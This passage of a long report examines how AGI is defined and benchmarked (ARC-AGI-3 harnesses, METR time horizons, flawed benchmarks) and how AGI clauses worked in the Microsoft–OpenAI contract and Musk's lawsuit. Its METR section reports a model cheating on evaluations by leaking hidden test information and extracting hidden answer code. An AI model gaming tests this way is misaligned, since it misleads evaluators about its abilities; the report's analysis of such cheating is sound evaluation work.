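| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

ZDNet Korea's *범용 인공지능, 2028년에 온다* explains that GPT-5 scored zero for long-term memory storage because it could not keep learning from new experience after training. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only these two totals on their website, although OpenAI had released stronger models since GPT-5.

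*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) criticises the use of a plain average, which lets a high score in one ability make up for a low score in another. The choice of average matters only for thresholds below 100%, since a system can reach 100% only with full marks in every ability. Adam Khoja, one of Hendrycks's co-authors, has made forecasts about a score of 95%, according to ZDNet Korea. A system could reach 95% with 9.5 points for each ability, or with nine perfect scores and half marks for storing memories, and the second system might be of little use for a job that has to be learned over months. A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root, would give GPT-5 a total of zero.

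Hendrycks and colleagues specify kinds of task rather than a fixed set of questions, and they let anyone assess by hand whether a system can do them. This makes the test harder to train for, but two assessors may arrive at different totals. Hendrycks and colleagues also deliberately leave out physical skills and specialised professional know-how, so a system could in principle score 100% without being able to replace any particular professional.

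### Learning something new

François Chollet, the AI researcher behind the ARC-AGI benchmarks, thinks performance is the wrong thing to measure. With enough training data, a developer can make a system skilled at almost any known task, so skill alone shows little about intelligence. Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill at tasks it has not prepared for. Suppose two players start with the same knowledge and reach the same standard at a new game, one after 10 rounds and the other after 10,000. They are equally skilled, but by Chollet's definition the player who needed 10 rounds is far more intelligent.

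*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, defines AGI as the ability to "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". ARC Prize's newest benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, consists of simple turn-based games that come without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and plan how to reach it. ARC Prize tested the games on about 500 members of the public. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by the people who completed it. An AI system that takes many more actions to find a solution therefore scores lower than one that quickly works out how the game functions.

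### The length and value of work

The research group METR (2026) measures AI systems by the length of the tasks they can complete. It uses software tasks and estimates how long each would take a skilled person. It then fits a curve to a system's successes and failures:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

Here t is the time a skilled person needs, β is how sharply the success rate falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the system succeeds half the time. With base-2 logarithms and a β of 1, a hypothetical system with a 10-hour horizon would complete about 88% of tasks that take a person two and a half hours and about 12% of those that take 40 hours.

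The invented system, which has a 10-hour horizon, fails at half of 10-hour jobs and reaches an 80% success rate only on tasks of just under four hours. A 10-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that anyone could rely on the system for a 10-hour job. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that it also doesn't mean the system can run for 10 hours.

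Economic criteria measure how much paid work AI can do. The definition in OpenAI's Charter is one example. Another, which Aguilera Briones describes as common in forecasting, is the ability to automate more than 90% of the economic roles that existed in 2025, whether or not employers have adopted the technology. This threshold specifies which year's roles count, which the Charter does not, and slow adoption by employers does not delay it. But it is hard to show that AI could do a job until somebody has tried it in that job.

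Benchmarks of office work are a partial substitute. Business Standard reports that Astra scored 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a set of realistic office tasks, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests whether a model can automate a multi-step workflow. The second score would show that Astra can automate 41.4% of office work only if the tasks represented that work in the right proportions. An employer may also gain little from a system that completes two in five workflows if a person has to check which ones it completed.

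Economic measures also face a more basic objection. Aguilera Briones notes that a machine can displace a worker because it is cheap, without coming close to human cognition. This is a serious problem for someone who wants to know how capable the machine is, though it hardly affects a finance ministry planning for lost income tax.

### One claim against five definitions

Aguilera Briones tested how much the choice of definition matters by judging one claim under five families of definition, using evidence from 2024 and 2025. The claim was that current generative systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Aguilera Briones wrote it to represent a common line of argument and did not attribute it to anyone. The claim held under only one of the five families.

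| What the definition counts | Example | Verdict on the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Performance on tasks | Better than people at many cognitive tasks | Certified, if the chosen tasks are broad enough |
| Work taken over | OpenAI's Charter | Undecided without evidence about jobs |
| Place on a scale of capability | *Levels of AGI* | Not certified |
| Match with the full range of human abilities | Hendrycks and colleagues | Not certified |
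| Efficiency in learning new skills | ARC-AGI | Not certified |

The performance definition is the easiest to satisfy, partly because whoever makes the claim also chooses the tasks. The claim and the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues both compare a system with a well-educated adult. They lead to opposite answers because the claim requires the system to beat that adult at many things, while the definition requires it to match the adult at everything on its list.

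Aguilera Briones alone chose the definitions, wrote the claim and did the scoring, and nobody has replicated the exercise. The paper acknowledges this and calls the result a demonstration, not a validation. Some of the evidence is also out of date. The verdict on learning efficiency relied on a 2025 competition in which the best entry scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2, and Astra has since done far better on the newer, harder version of the benchmark. But the general point, that the answer varies with the definition, doesn't depend on the individual verdicts.

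Suppose, then, that two parties do agree on a definition, a test and a pass mark.

### A 90% pass mark on ARC-AGI-3

If two companies had agreed that AGI arrives when a system scores at least 90% on ARC-AGI-3, they could disagree about whether GPT-6 Astra met that threshold. ARC Prize reports a score of 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another. A harness is the software around a model that controls its tools, memory and context during a test.

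ARC Prize's Standard harness works the same way for every company's models. A model can write notes and carry them forward, but it loses the private reasoning behind its earlier moves. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves that reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations so that the model can still use its earlier work. ARC Prize ran Astra on both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort.

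| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline figures come from different reasoning settings as well as different harnesses. At the maximum setting, Astra scored 62.7% in the standard harness and 98.6% in the adapter. With a 90% pass mark, it would still fail at every listed setting in the standard harness and pass at every one in the adapter. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* observes that Astra with reasoning switched off in the adapter beat Astra at full effort in the standard harness by 34 points. TNW also admits that its launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9% in the adapter with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% in the standard harness, which made the improvement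 between the two models look larger than it was.

The argument about harnesses had begun before Astra. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages when a conversation passed 175,000 characters. With the reasoning kept and the old messages condensed, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. The paper argues that testers should use the settings customers use.

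Both sides have a reasonable case. ARC Prize wants a common interface so that it can compare companies, and it believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under the standard conditions. OpenAI wants to know what its product can do. Burnell and colleagues also favour testing the whole system, including any built-in tools, but they acknowledge a drawback, which is that the intelligence testers attribute to a model then depends on the harness, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. They want the human comparison group to have the same tools as the machine. By that standard the adapter seems fair, since people playing a game can remember what they were thinking a minute ago. A harness that lets the model write and run its own programs, which ARC Prize also tried, would be harder to defend, because the human players had neither a code interpreter nor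 a scratch pad.

The pass mark is open to question. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games, so a typical person would fail a test that requires 90%. ARC Prize says that humans can solve every game. Both claims can be true, probably because the baseline for each level comes only from the people who finished it. If a company set the pass mark at 50%, close to the average tester's score, Astra would pass on both harnesses at the three highest reasoning settings.

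### A 40-hour time horizon

A threshold based on METR's time horizon has a different problem, which is that models can cheat on the tests used to measure it. Suppose a contract sets the milestone at a 50% horizon of 40 hours, roughly a working week. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with its usual harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test or using methods that the task forbids. In some intermediate submissions, Sol included code that revealed information about the hidden tests METR would use to mark its work. On another task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

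METR normally counts such attempts as failures, which gives Sol a horizon of about 11.3 hours, well short of 40. Discarding them raises the estimate to 71 hours, so Sol passes, and counting them as successes raises it above 270 hours. The choice also changes the order of the leading models. At 11.3 hours, Sol is roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind its Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

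A model that reads the answer has not shown that it can do the work, which is a reason to count the attempt as a failure. Discarding the attempt may seem fairer, since the model has not shown that it can't do the work either, but this left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that reveal most about a horizon of this length. The case for counting the attempts as successes is the weakest, although somebody worried about what a model could do in a cyberattack might regard skill at finding loopholes as part of its ability.

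Whoever writes the criterion must also decide how to handle statistical uncertainty. The 95% interval around the 11.3-hour estimate runs from 5 to 40 hours, and the interval around the 71-hour estimate runs from 13 to 11,400 hours. If a contract required the lower end of the interval to exceed 40 hours, the system would fall short under both treatments. That rule would be cautious for a payment but reckless for a safety duty, because it would treat a system as harmless until testers were almost certain that it wasn't.

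METR considered none of its figures a robust measurement of what Sol could do. It had already said in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks, so the imaginary contract set its threshold at a length that the test could not measure well. METR instead used other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities to judge that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art. That conclusion is fairly well grounded, but it rests on expert judgement rather than the test result.

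### Faulty questions and short-lived tests

Even a well-specified test may contain mistakes. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. In June 2026, nearly a year after launching the hardest tier, Epoch published a corrected edition that addressed errors in 42% of the problems, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*.

SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real software faults, had more serious flaws. OpenAI audited 138 of its 500 problems, the ones that models often failed to solve, and found that at least 59.4% of those had flawed tests that reject correct solutions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. A system that solved every problem correctly could therefore score only about 84% and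 fail a contract that required 90%. A system might still pass by memorising the answers that the tests accept, and OpenAI found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training.

Tests also become less difficult as AI models improve. When FrontierMath's hardest tier launched in July 2025, the best score was about 5%, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026). Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected edition 14 months later. ARC-AGI-3 stayed difficult for even less time. ARC Prize released it in March 2026, and GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. By September, Astra had reached 62.7% on the standard harness.

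ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI, even once AI could finish the games. In the adapter, at the maximum reasoning setting, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The test's designers misjudged what would stay difficult, and a lawyer choosing a pass mark several years ahead is unlikely to do better.

### Goodhart's law

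In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to break down once policymakers rely on them for control. People usually state Goodhart's law more simply as the rule that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. When little depends on a benchmark score, it rises mainly because developers build better models. Once money or prestige depends on the score, developers may also train on similar questions, tune the instructions or report only the best of many attempts. The score then rises faster than the ability it was supposed to indicate. A contract that pays out at a certain score creates an incentive to do this as soon as the parties sign it.

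Sol's behaviour in METR's tests is a version of the same problem, except that the model finds the shortcut rather than the company. The difference between 11.3 and 270 hours gives some idea of how much a shortcut can change a result. The evidence of a shortcut is weaker for Astra. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports warnings from independent researchers that Astra's record scores rely on heavy prompt optimisation, but that is hard to distinguish from setting up a model properly.

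Keeping the questions secret prevents a developer from training on the exact items, though not from training on thousands of similar puzzles. Burnell and colleagues recommend secrecy, and ARC Prize takes its official scores from unpublished games.

### Does a test measure what its name says?

Psychologists use the term "construct validity" for whether a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. Burnell and colleagues give the example of a test of memory for historical events. If the system can search the internet, the test measures its ability to search rather than its memory.

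Tests borrowed from psychology raise a harder version of this problem. People who can repeat long lists of digits also tend to do well on some other mental tasks, so a psychologist can learn something general from a narrow exercise. But researchers established these links by testing people, and Aguilera Briones points out that it remains an open question whether the same items measure the same property in a machine. For example, nobody would infer much about a computer's ability to think from the fact that it can store a million digits.

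The same doubt applies to ARC-AGI-3. Greg Kamradt, the president of ARC Prize, wrote on OpenAI's launch page that Astra was "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark", a claim limited to the benchmark itself. ARC Prize says that the games follow fixed rules and have definite goals, unlike most of real life, and that high scores on them are not proof of AGI. Skill at working out unfamiliar puzzles is probably useful elsewhere, but researchers would still need to show how much it helps with running a clinic or managing a building site. Burnell and colleagues accept that researchers have also yet to establish the connection between their own ten faculties and real-world performance.

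### What a drafter can fix in advance

Despite these problems, measurable criteria are still better than recognition on sight, because the disagreements they leave are more specific. ARC Prize and OpenAI agree that Astra scored 62.7% on one harness and 99.9% on the other, and they agree on what caused the gap. For the two companies with the 90% pass mark, the only open question is which harness the 90% applies to, and they could have settled that with one line in their agreement.

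Such a clause might require a score of at least 90% on the unpublished games of ARC-AGI-3, with the Standard harness, at any reasoning setting, in a run by ARC Prize. Astra does not meet this requirement. A clause based on time horizons could specify the version of METR's tasks, count detected cheating as failure and use the central estimate. Sol fails that one, with a time horizon of 11.3 hours. If the parties settle these details early, neither will know which choices favour it, so both have reason to pick sensible ones. The cost of testing is not a major obstacle, since ARC Prize's runs of Astra cost between about $17,000 and $50,000 each.

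Cowen and Marcus had no comparable text for judging o3 because they had not agreed beforehand on what would count as AGI. To settle their argument, they would have had to write a criterion after seeing the system, when each already knew which wording would let him win.

Fixing the choices in advance has limits. METR had a rule for cheating before it tested Sol, applied the rule, got a clear number and still did not believe it. A drafter can ensure that a test gives an answer, but not that the answer is correct. Applying the rule also takes some judgement, since somebody has to decide whether the model broke the rules or found a clever solution. And drafters can only settle the questions they think of. ARC Prize began to report results from both harnesses on its leaderboard after it tested Astra, so a contract from the spring that referred only to "the ARC-AGI-3 score" would have seemed precise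 when the parties signed it but later left unclear which result counted.

Better drafting can solve some of these problems. A contract can name the edition of a benchmark, say what happens if the publisher corrects or withdraws it, and require passes on several unrelated tests so that a fault in one does not decide the outcome. Each addition makes the rule more expensive to write, in Kaplow's terms, and gives the parties another phrase to argue over. The harder problem is that a test fixed in advance stays fixed when people learn more about it. Suppose someone in March 2026 had defined AGI as a score of 90% on ARC-AGI-3 and had allowed each company its own harness. In September they would have had to accept that AGI had arrived because of results on a set of puzzle games, although the games' designers do not make that claim.

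## What happened when contracts depended on AGI?

From July 2019 to April 2026, Microsoft stood to lose rights under its contract with OpenAI if OpenAI reached AGI. OpenAI never declared that it had, and no court ever interpreted the clause. The clause still affected what each company could demand from the other, because both had to plan for the possibility that someone might invoke it.

### What Microsoft stood to lose

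In 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI and provided computing infrastructure in exchange for access to its technology (The Daily Star, *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract*). *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the limit on that access through the companies' announcements. In the first, OpenAI offered to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", and Microsoft's commercial rights would not extend to AGI itself. This limit fit OpenAI's nonprofit mission to make AGI benefit everyone, which would have been hard to reconcile with selling AGI to one company in advance.

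The 36-page contract from 2019 became public in 2026 as an exhibit in a lawsuit. According to TechYes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), it uses the Charter's definition almost word for word, but refers to "a highly autonomous system" where the Charter has "systems". The singular could matter because ten specialised systems that each outperformed people at one kind of work might together meet the Charter's definition without any one of them meeting the contract's. The contract also inherits the Charter's other gaps, such as not specifying what "most" counts.

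Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI alone could decide whether AGI had been reached until October 2025. According to OpenAI's published account of its structure, the board of its nonprofit parent made this decision. The board's independent directors held no shares in the business, which gave some protection against a declaration made for money. But they were responsible for OpenAI, not Microsoft, and relied on OpenAI's staff for information about its systems.

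A vague clause carried little risk in 2019, when AGI seemed far away and Microsoft had $1 billion at stake. By October 2025, Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion, and its products relied on OpenAI's models.

### The $100 billion profit test

In December 2024 the technology publication The Information reported that a 2023 agreement between the companies had tied AGI to profit. Neither company had published the wording, and summaries of the report differ in ways that would matter to a court.

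Willison quotes an account in which OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems had "the ability to generate" the maximum total profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Slashdot's *Microsoft-OpenAI Deal Defines AGI as $100 Billion Profit Milestone* refers to systems generating that sum and does not mention ability. In Thurrott's *Microsoft, OpenAI Tied AGI Metric to Profits, Not Intelligence*, the writer assumes the figure is annual but says he could not open the original report.

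A company earning $20 billion a year would reach a total of $100 billion after five years but would never earn $100 billion a year. If the ability to earn $100 billion were enough, the profit test would require a judgement about the future. OpenAI could claim the milestone before earning anything, based on a forecast that Microsoft's accountants could dispute.

It is also unclear whether the profit test replaced the test of intelligence or was added to it. According to The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*, the systems had to outperform humans at most commercially valuable work and also produce the returns. Under that reading, a very profitable chatbot with narrow abilities would not count, and someone would still have to interpret the Charter's wording. *Wired* instead reported in June 2025 that the profit test was a separate milestone called "sufficient AGI", which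 OpenAI could claim only if Microsoft agreed. It also reported that OpenAI's board could still declare AGI by itself under the Charter definition.

The number probably came from the payouts that Microsoft's investments were supposed to earn, not from a theory of intelligence. An unsigned dossier, Ithildin's *Musk v Altman 4:24-cv-04722*, cites a court order for these payouts, which were $20 billion on the first investment, $12 billion on the second and $60 billion on the third, or $92 billion in total. If the figures are right, the test roughly measured whether OpenAI could pay its investors what it had promised them.

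That makes sense for an investor, since Microsoft would keep its rights until its return was secure, but profit is a poor proxy for AGI. OpenAI was losing money and did not expect an annual profit until 2029. If the test required actual profits, AGI in the contractual sense was many years away, regardless of what the systems could do.

### What a declaration was worth

Besides its licence, Microsoft received a share of OpenAI's revenue. Slashdot puts the share at 20% in its summary of The Information's report, though the companies' announcements don't give the rate. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* also mentions 20%, but for payments from Microsoft to OpenAI on sales of OpenAI's models through Azure, Microsoft's cloud service.

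Even if the contract stays the same, a declaration of AGI that ends Microsoft's 20% share of OpenAI's revenue becomes more valuable to OpenAI as that revenue grows. In 2024 OpenAI projected revenue of $4 billion, which would make the share worth $800 million. If revenue reaches $20 billion in a year, the share is worth $4 billion, which OpenAI would keep after such a declaration.

Microsoft's stake in OpenAI, about 27% since October 2025, reduces the conflict. If OpenAI keeps an extra $4 billion a year, Microsoft's share of that is worth roughly $1.1 billion. Microsoft's net loss is then about $2.9 billion a year, and OpenAI's other owners gain the same amount.

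Suppose that experts would honestly disagree for three years about whether a series of models was AGI. OpenAI would save about $12 billion by declaring AGI at the start of that period instead of the end. Even a scrupulous company would be a poor judge with that incentive, because it would find the arguments for the early date unusually persuasive. Microsoft would have good financial reasons to dispute almost any declaration, so outsiders would learn very little about the system from its objection.

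OpenAI also had reasons to hold back. It depended on Microsoft for computing power, and a declaration that looked like a trick would have made other investors wary of its contracts. It would also have had to explain why it was still racing competitors after announcing that AGI had arrived. These reasons may help explain why OpenAI never used the power, though its systems may not have been good enough for anyone there to try.

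### The 2025 dispute

By 2025 Microsoft wanted the clause removed, according to OODA Loop's summary of press reporting. Unnamed people familiar with the talks said that OpenAI executives, including Altman, believed they were close to being able to declare AGI. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, doubted that such a benchmark could be reached. Each man's opinion favoured his own company, but it may also have been sincere, since researchers with no stake in the contract disagree just as widely.

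An unpublished OpenAI paper with the working title "Five Levels of General AI Capabilities" sorted AI systems into stages and did not mark one point as AGI. Unnamed sources told *Wired* that the paper might make a later declaration of AGI harder, because OpenAI would have put specific claims about levels of ability on record.

If OpenAI had published a scale that placed its best model at the second of five levels, Microsoft could have cited the scale in court against a declaration of AGI. The sources may have been wrong about how much this worried OpenAI's leaders. Still, a contract that rewards a company for declaring AGI gives it a reason not to write down how anyone could check the claim. This also hurts outsiders, because OpenAI is one of the few organisations that can test its most capable models before release.

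OpenAI also wanted to turn its business into a more conventional company, which would be much easier with Microsoft's agreement. The right to declare AGI was therefore useful in the negotiation whether or not OpenAI intended to use it. Fortune reported that Microsoft was worried about a premature declaration, and that observers saw OpenAI's power to make one as a way to change or end Microsoft's rights.

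### The expert panel

The companies reached an agreement in October 2025. Microsoft supported the restructuring and took a stake of about 27%, worth around $135 billion. OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent expert panel would now verify any declaration of AGI, and that some of Microsoft's rights would no longer depend on AGI. A second amendment in April 2026 addressed the remaining rights.

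| Microsoft's right | Published terms, October 2025 | Published terms, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Licence to models and products | Through 2032, including models after AGI | Through 2032, no longer exclusive |
| Access to confidential research methods | Until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first | Not mentioned |
| Exclusive access to OpenAI's models for outside developers through Azure | Until AGI | Ended |
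| Share of OpenAI's revenue | Until the panel verified AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |

The 2019 clause had been about the licence, which from October 2025 no longer depended on AGI. If the panel had decided wrongly, Microsoft would therefore have lost its revenue share and exclusivity but kept the models in its products.

The panel addressed Microsoft's main complaint, that OpenAI would judge its own claim to have reached AGI. But the panel's published role was to verify a declaration by OpenAI, so Microsoft could not start the process if OpenAI declared nothing. The panel would protect Microsoft against a premature declaration, but nobody could use it to correct a late one.

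Microsoft had one possible reason to want a declaration, which would apparently have lifted a limit on its training compute. The agreement allowed Microsoft to develop AGI independently, but if it used OpenAI's intellectual property to do so before a declaration, its models had to stay within compute thresholds. The companies described these thresholds as much larger than the systems behind the leading models of the day. Any engineer could calculate training compute, unlike the contract's AGI trigger, which nobody could measure. The prospect of losing the limit gave OpenAI a small reason to delay a declaration.

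Having a panel verify claims does little to discourage speculative ones. If OpenAI thought the panel had a one-in-ten chance of agreeing, a declaration would still have an expected value of $400 million for each year of payments it might save, before accounting for legal costs and embarrassment. Parties can discourage such claims by making the losing side pay the panel's costs or by requiring a long wait before another attempt. The October announcement mentions no such terms.

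Microsoft and OpenAI did not publish the definition of AGI that the panel would apply. They also did not name its members or explain who would choose them, how many would have to agree, what evidence they would see or whether anyone could appeal. The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* noted that the members, criteria and definition were undisclosed, and added that Altman and Nadella, on a joint podcast, had no shared definition or timeline. Private companies don't have to publish their contracts, but outsiders could not tell from the word "independent" whether the panel would have been any good, and nobody ever saw it at work.

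### The clause disappears

On 27 February 2026, the day OpenAI announced new funding and a partnership with Amazon, OpenAI and Microsoft issued a joint statement to reassure people that their own arrangement still stood (OpenAI, 2026). It included the sentence "AGI definition and processes are unchanged" but did not give the definition. The 2019 wording became public only through the lawsuit. The reported profit test suggests that at least one later agreement changed that wording.

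The arrangement lasted two more months. According to The Decoder, the immediate cause of the new negotiations was OpenAI's plan to sell products through Amazon's cloud service, which Microsoft thought might breach their contract. Resolving that dispute didn't require settling any question about AGI, but the companies removed the contract's dependence on AGI while they were rewriting it.

OpenAI (2026) published terms on 27 April under which its payments continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", at the same percentage and subject to a total cap. Microsoft posted the same wording. The announcement doesn't use the term AGI or give the size of the cap. Willison concluded that the AGI clause no longer applied, and Foley (2026), in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*, read the phrase the same way.

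Brockman confirmed this from OpenAI's side at the Astra briefing in September, when he said that AGI no longer triggered anything in a contract. Siegler thought OpenAI was by then using AGI as a marketing term, since doing so had no downside. The timing fits that reading, as Brockman welcomed journalists to the "AGI era" a little over four months after the amendment. Under the October terms, Microsoft's lawyers would have wanted to know whether OpenAI was about to ask the panel to end $4 billion or more of annual payments, and Brockman would probably have chosen his words more carefully.

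Calendar dates and a cap serve most of the commercial purposes that the AGI clause had come to serve. With them, both companies can tell when the payments stop without having an expert examine a model. But they do not keep AGI itself out of a commercial licence, which was the purpose of the original limit. If OpenAI builds AGI in 2028, Microsoft's licence will cover it. The companies resolved their dispute partly by giving up the public-interest term that had caused it, and the public was not represented in the negotiation.

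### How a court might have read the clause

If OpenAI had declared AGI in 2024 and Microsoft had sued, a judge would have applied ordinary contract law to an unusual term. The details would have depended on which law governed the contract, but American and English courts use broadly similar principles.

Microsoft might first have argued that the term was too indefinite to enforce. The *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of American law, requires terms to be certain enough for a court to tell whether someone has broken the contract and what the remedy should be. In *Joseph Martin, Jr., Delicatessen v. Schumacher* (1981), New York's highest court refused to enforce an option to renew a lease at a rent "to be agreed upon", because the lease gave no method for setting the rent. Eight years later, in *Cobble Hill Nursing Home v. Henry & Warren*, the same court enforced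 an option to buy a nursing home at a price not yet known, because the parties had agreed that a state agency would set it.

A clause that said only that rights end "when AGI is achieved" would be closer to the lease. But judges try hard to avoid this result, especially when companies have spent years and billions of dollars performing a contract. They would look at the Charter definition, what the negotiators wrote to each other and how people in the industry used the term. This evidence would help more with clear cases than with a system that informed people disagree about.

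If the judge found the AGI term too vague, they would probably strike it out and enforce the rest of the agreement. Microsoft's rights would then continue without the limit. Vagueness therefore tends to favour the party that benefits from the existing arrangement. The burden of proof does too, because the party that relies on an event usually has to show that it happened.

OpenAI's reply to this argument was that the contract left the decision to OpenAI. Courts have long dealt with clauses that depend on one party's satisfaction, and they read them in two ways. When the subject is practical quality or mechanical fitness, they usually ask whether a reasonable person would be satisfied. In *Morin Building Products v. Baystone Construction* (1983), a representative of General Motors rejected the aluminium walls of a factory because the finish looked uneven in bright sunlight from a sharp angle.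 The contract gave General Motors, as the owner, the final decision, but a federal appeals court held that the rejection had to be reasonable, and the supplier won.

When the subject is taste or a complicated personal judgement, courts ask only whether the party was honestly satisfied. The California Supreme Court took this approach in *Mattei v. Hopper* (1958), where a developer had agreed to buy land if he could obtain leases that he found satisfactory. The court thought judging a lease involved too many factors for a reasonable person's opinion to be a useful test. It also held that the duty to judge honestly was enough to make the developer's promise binding.

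An AGI clause could fall into either category. "Outperforms humans at most economically valuable work" sounds like a description of what a machine can do, which favours the reasonable-person test. A clause that left the matter to the board's judgement would be more like the one about the leases. The choice of test may matter less than usual, because reasonable and well-informed people reached opposite conclusions about the same model after the launch of Astra. OpenAI could therefore have passed even the stricter reasonable-person test with a declaration that half the field rejected.

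American law also reads a duty of good faith into every contract, so a party with discretion may not use it dishonestly or to take back something it has already sold. English law has no general duty of this kind, but its courts often require a party to use contractual discretion honestly and rationally. A board that declared AGI only to stop the payments would breach the duty of good faith. An email in which an executive admitted that the model was not AGI would be strong evidence for Microsoft, as would an internal scale that rated the model well below the top level.

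Without such evidence, bad faith is hard to prove. A company may have a financial motive for declaring AGI and also honestly believe the declaration, and the duty of good faith does not forbid it to profit from a right it bargained for. The duty would therefore work better against a declaration the company does not believe than against one it believes and benefits from.

### Expert determination

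Companies can avoid much of this through expert determination, a contract procedure in which a named expert, not a court, decides a technical question, such as the value of shares or the quality of a cargo. The expert can usually rely on their own investigation and knowledge, whereas in arbitration something like a private judge hears evidence and argument from both sides. The October announcement referred to an "independent expert panel" but did not specify which procedure the panel would follow.

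The main attraction of expert determination is finality, because the expert's decision usually binds both parties even if it is mistaken. In *Jones v Sherwood Computer Services*, an English case reported in 1992, the price of a company depended on its sales, and an independent accountant decided the sales figure. The losing side alleged mistakes, but the Court of Appeal refused to examine them because the accountant had done what the contract asked. A court may still intervene if there was fraud or collusion, if the expert materially departed from the instructions, or, where the contract allows it, if the error is obvious.

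The English Court of Appeal enforced this limit in *Veba Oil v Petrotrade* (2001). A contract for fuel specified a laboratory method for measuring density, and the inspector used a more modern one. The court held that the result did not bind the parties, even though the newer method was probably more accurate. The same reasoning would apply to the ARC-AGI-3 clause. If the contract required the Standard harness and the expert used the Provider Adapter, a court could set aside Astra's score of 99.9%, even if the expert had good reasons for preferring the adapter.

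If a contract asks an expert panel whether a system is AGI but doesn't define the term, the panel's decision may be harder to overturn than one reached under a detailed test, even though the parties never agreed on how to decide the question. The losing party can check a decision against precise instructions, but a panel given no definition has almost no instructions to depart from.

A party could probably still go to court by arguing that the panel had misread the contract, because judges often treat a contract's meaning as a legal question and leave only the technical facts to the expert. For example, if the panel measured "most" work by wages, OpenAI might argue that the contract required it to count occupations. Microsoft would reply that interpreting the contract was part of the panel's job. A drafter can prevent this dispute by stating that the panel's interpretation of AGI is also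 final. Microsoft and OpenAI may have done this, but they have not said so publicly. Such a clause would make the choice of panel members even more important.

### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later left it, sued the company in a California state court in February 2024. He asked the court to rule that GPT-4 was AGI and therefore outside Microsoft's licence. His complaint cited *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (2023), in which Microsoft researchers described GPT-4 as an early and still incomplete version of an AGI system.

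The request faced a serious obstacle because Musk was not a party to the contract with Microsoft, and outsiders can usually enforce a contract only if the parties intended to give them that right. The definition would also have caused him trouble, since GPT-4 was hardly "highly autonomous". GPT-4 scored 27% on the scale that Hendrycks and colleagues published the following year, but it would easily qualify under Agüera y Arcas's test of generality. A judge would have had to choose between these ideas or interpret the contract's words with very little help.

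No judge had to decide whether OpenAI had built AGI. Musk withdrew his lawsuit in June 2024 and sued again in federal court that August. At trial in Oakland in 2026, the main dispute was whether OpenAI had betrayed the charitable purpose for which Musk had given it money. Scripps News (2026) put his contribution at $38 million.

AGI was relevant throughout the trial because OpenAI's mission is to make it benefit humanity, but the lawyers rarely argued about it directly. The Information reported that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers told jurors that "this isn't a technical case" and described it as one about broken promises. She also barred both sides from discussing the risks of AGI in detail, partly to spare the jury.

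The nine jurors deliberated for less than two hours and found on 18 May that Musk had sued too late. Fortune (2026) reported that they applied a three-year time limit and did not rule on the merits of his complaint about OpenAI's change of structure. The jury was advisory, but the judge adopted its verdict and dismissed his claims. Musk said he would appeal, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

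The case therefore left open whether GPT-4 or any later model is AGI, what the definition in the 2019 contract means and who could have enforced the limit on Microsoft's licence. Outsiders learned more about the clause from the contract, which the trial made public, than from the verdict. A finding about GPT-4 would have had little effect on future payments, because Microsoft and OpenAI had stopped making them depend on AGI three weeks earlier.

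### Amazon's reported condition
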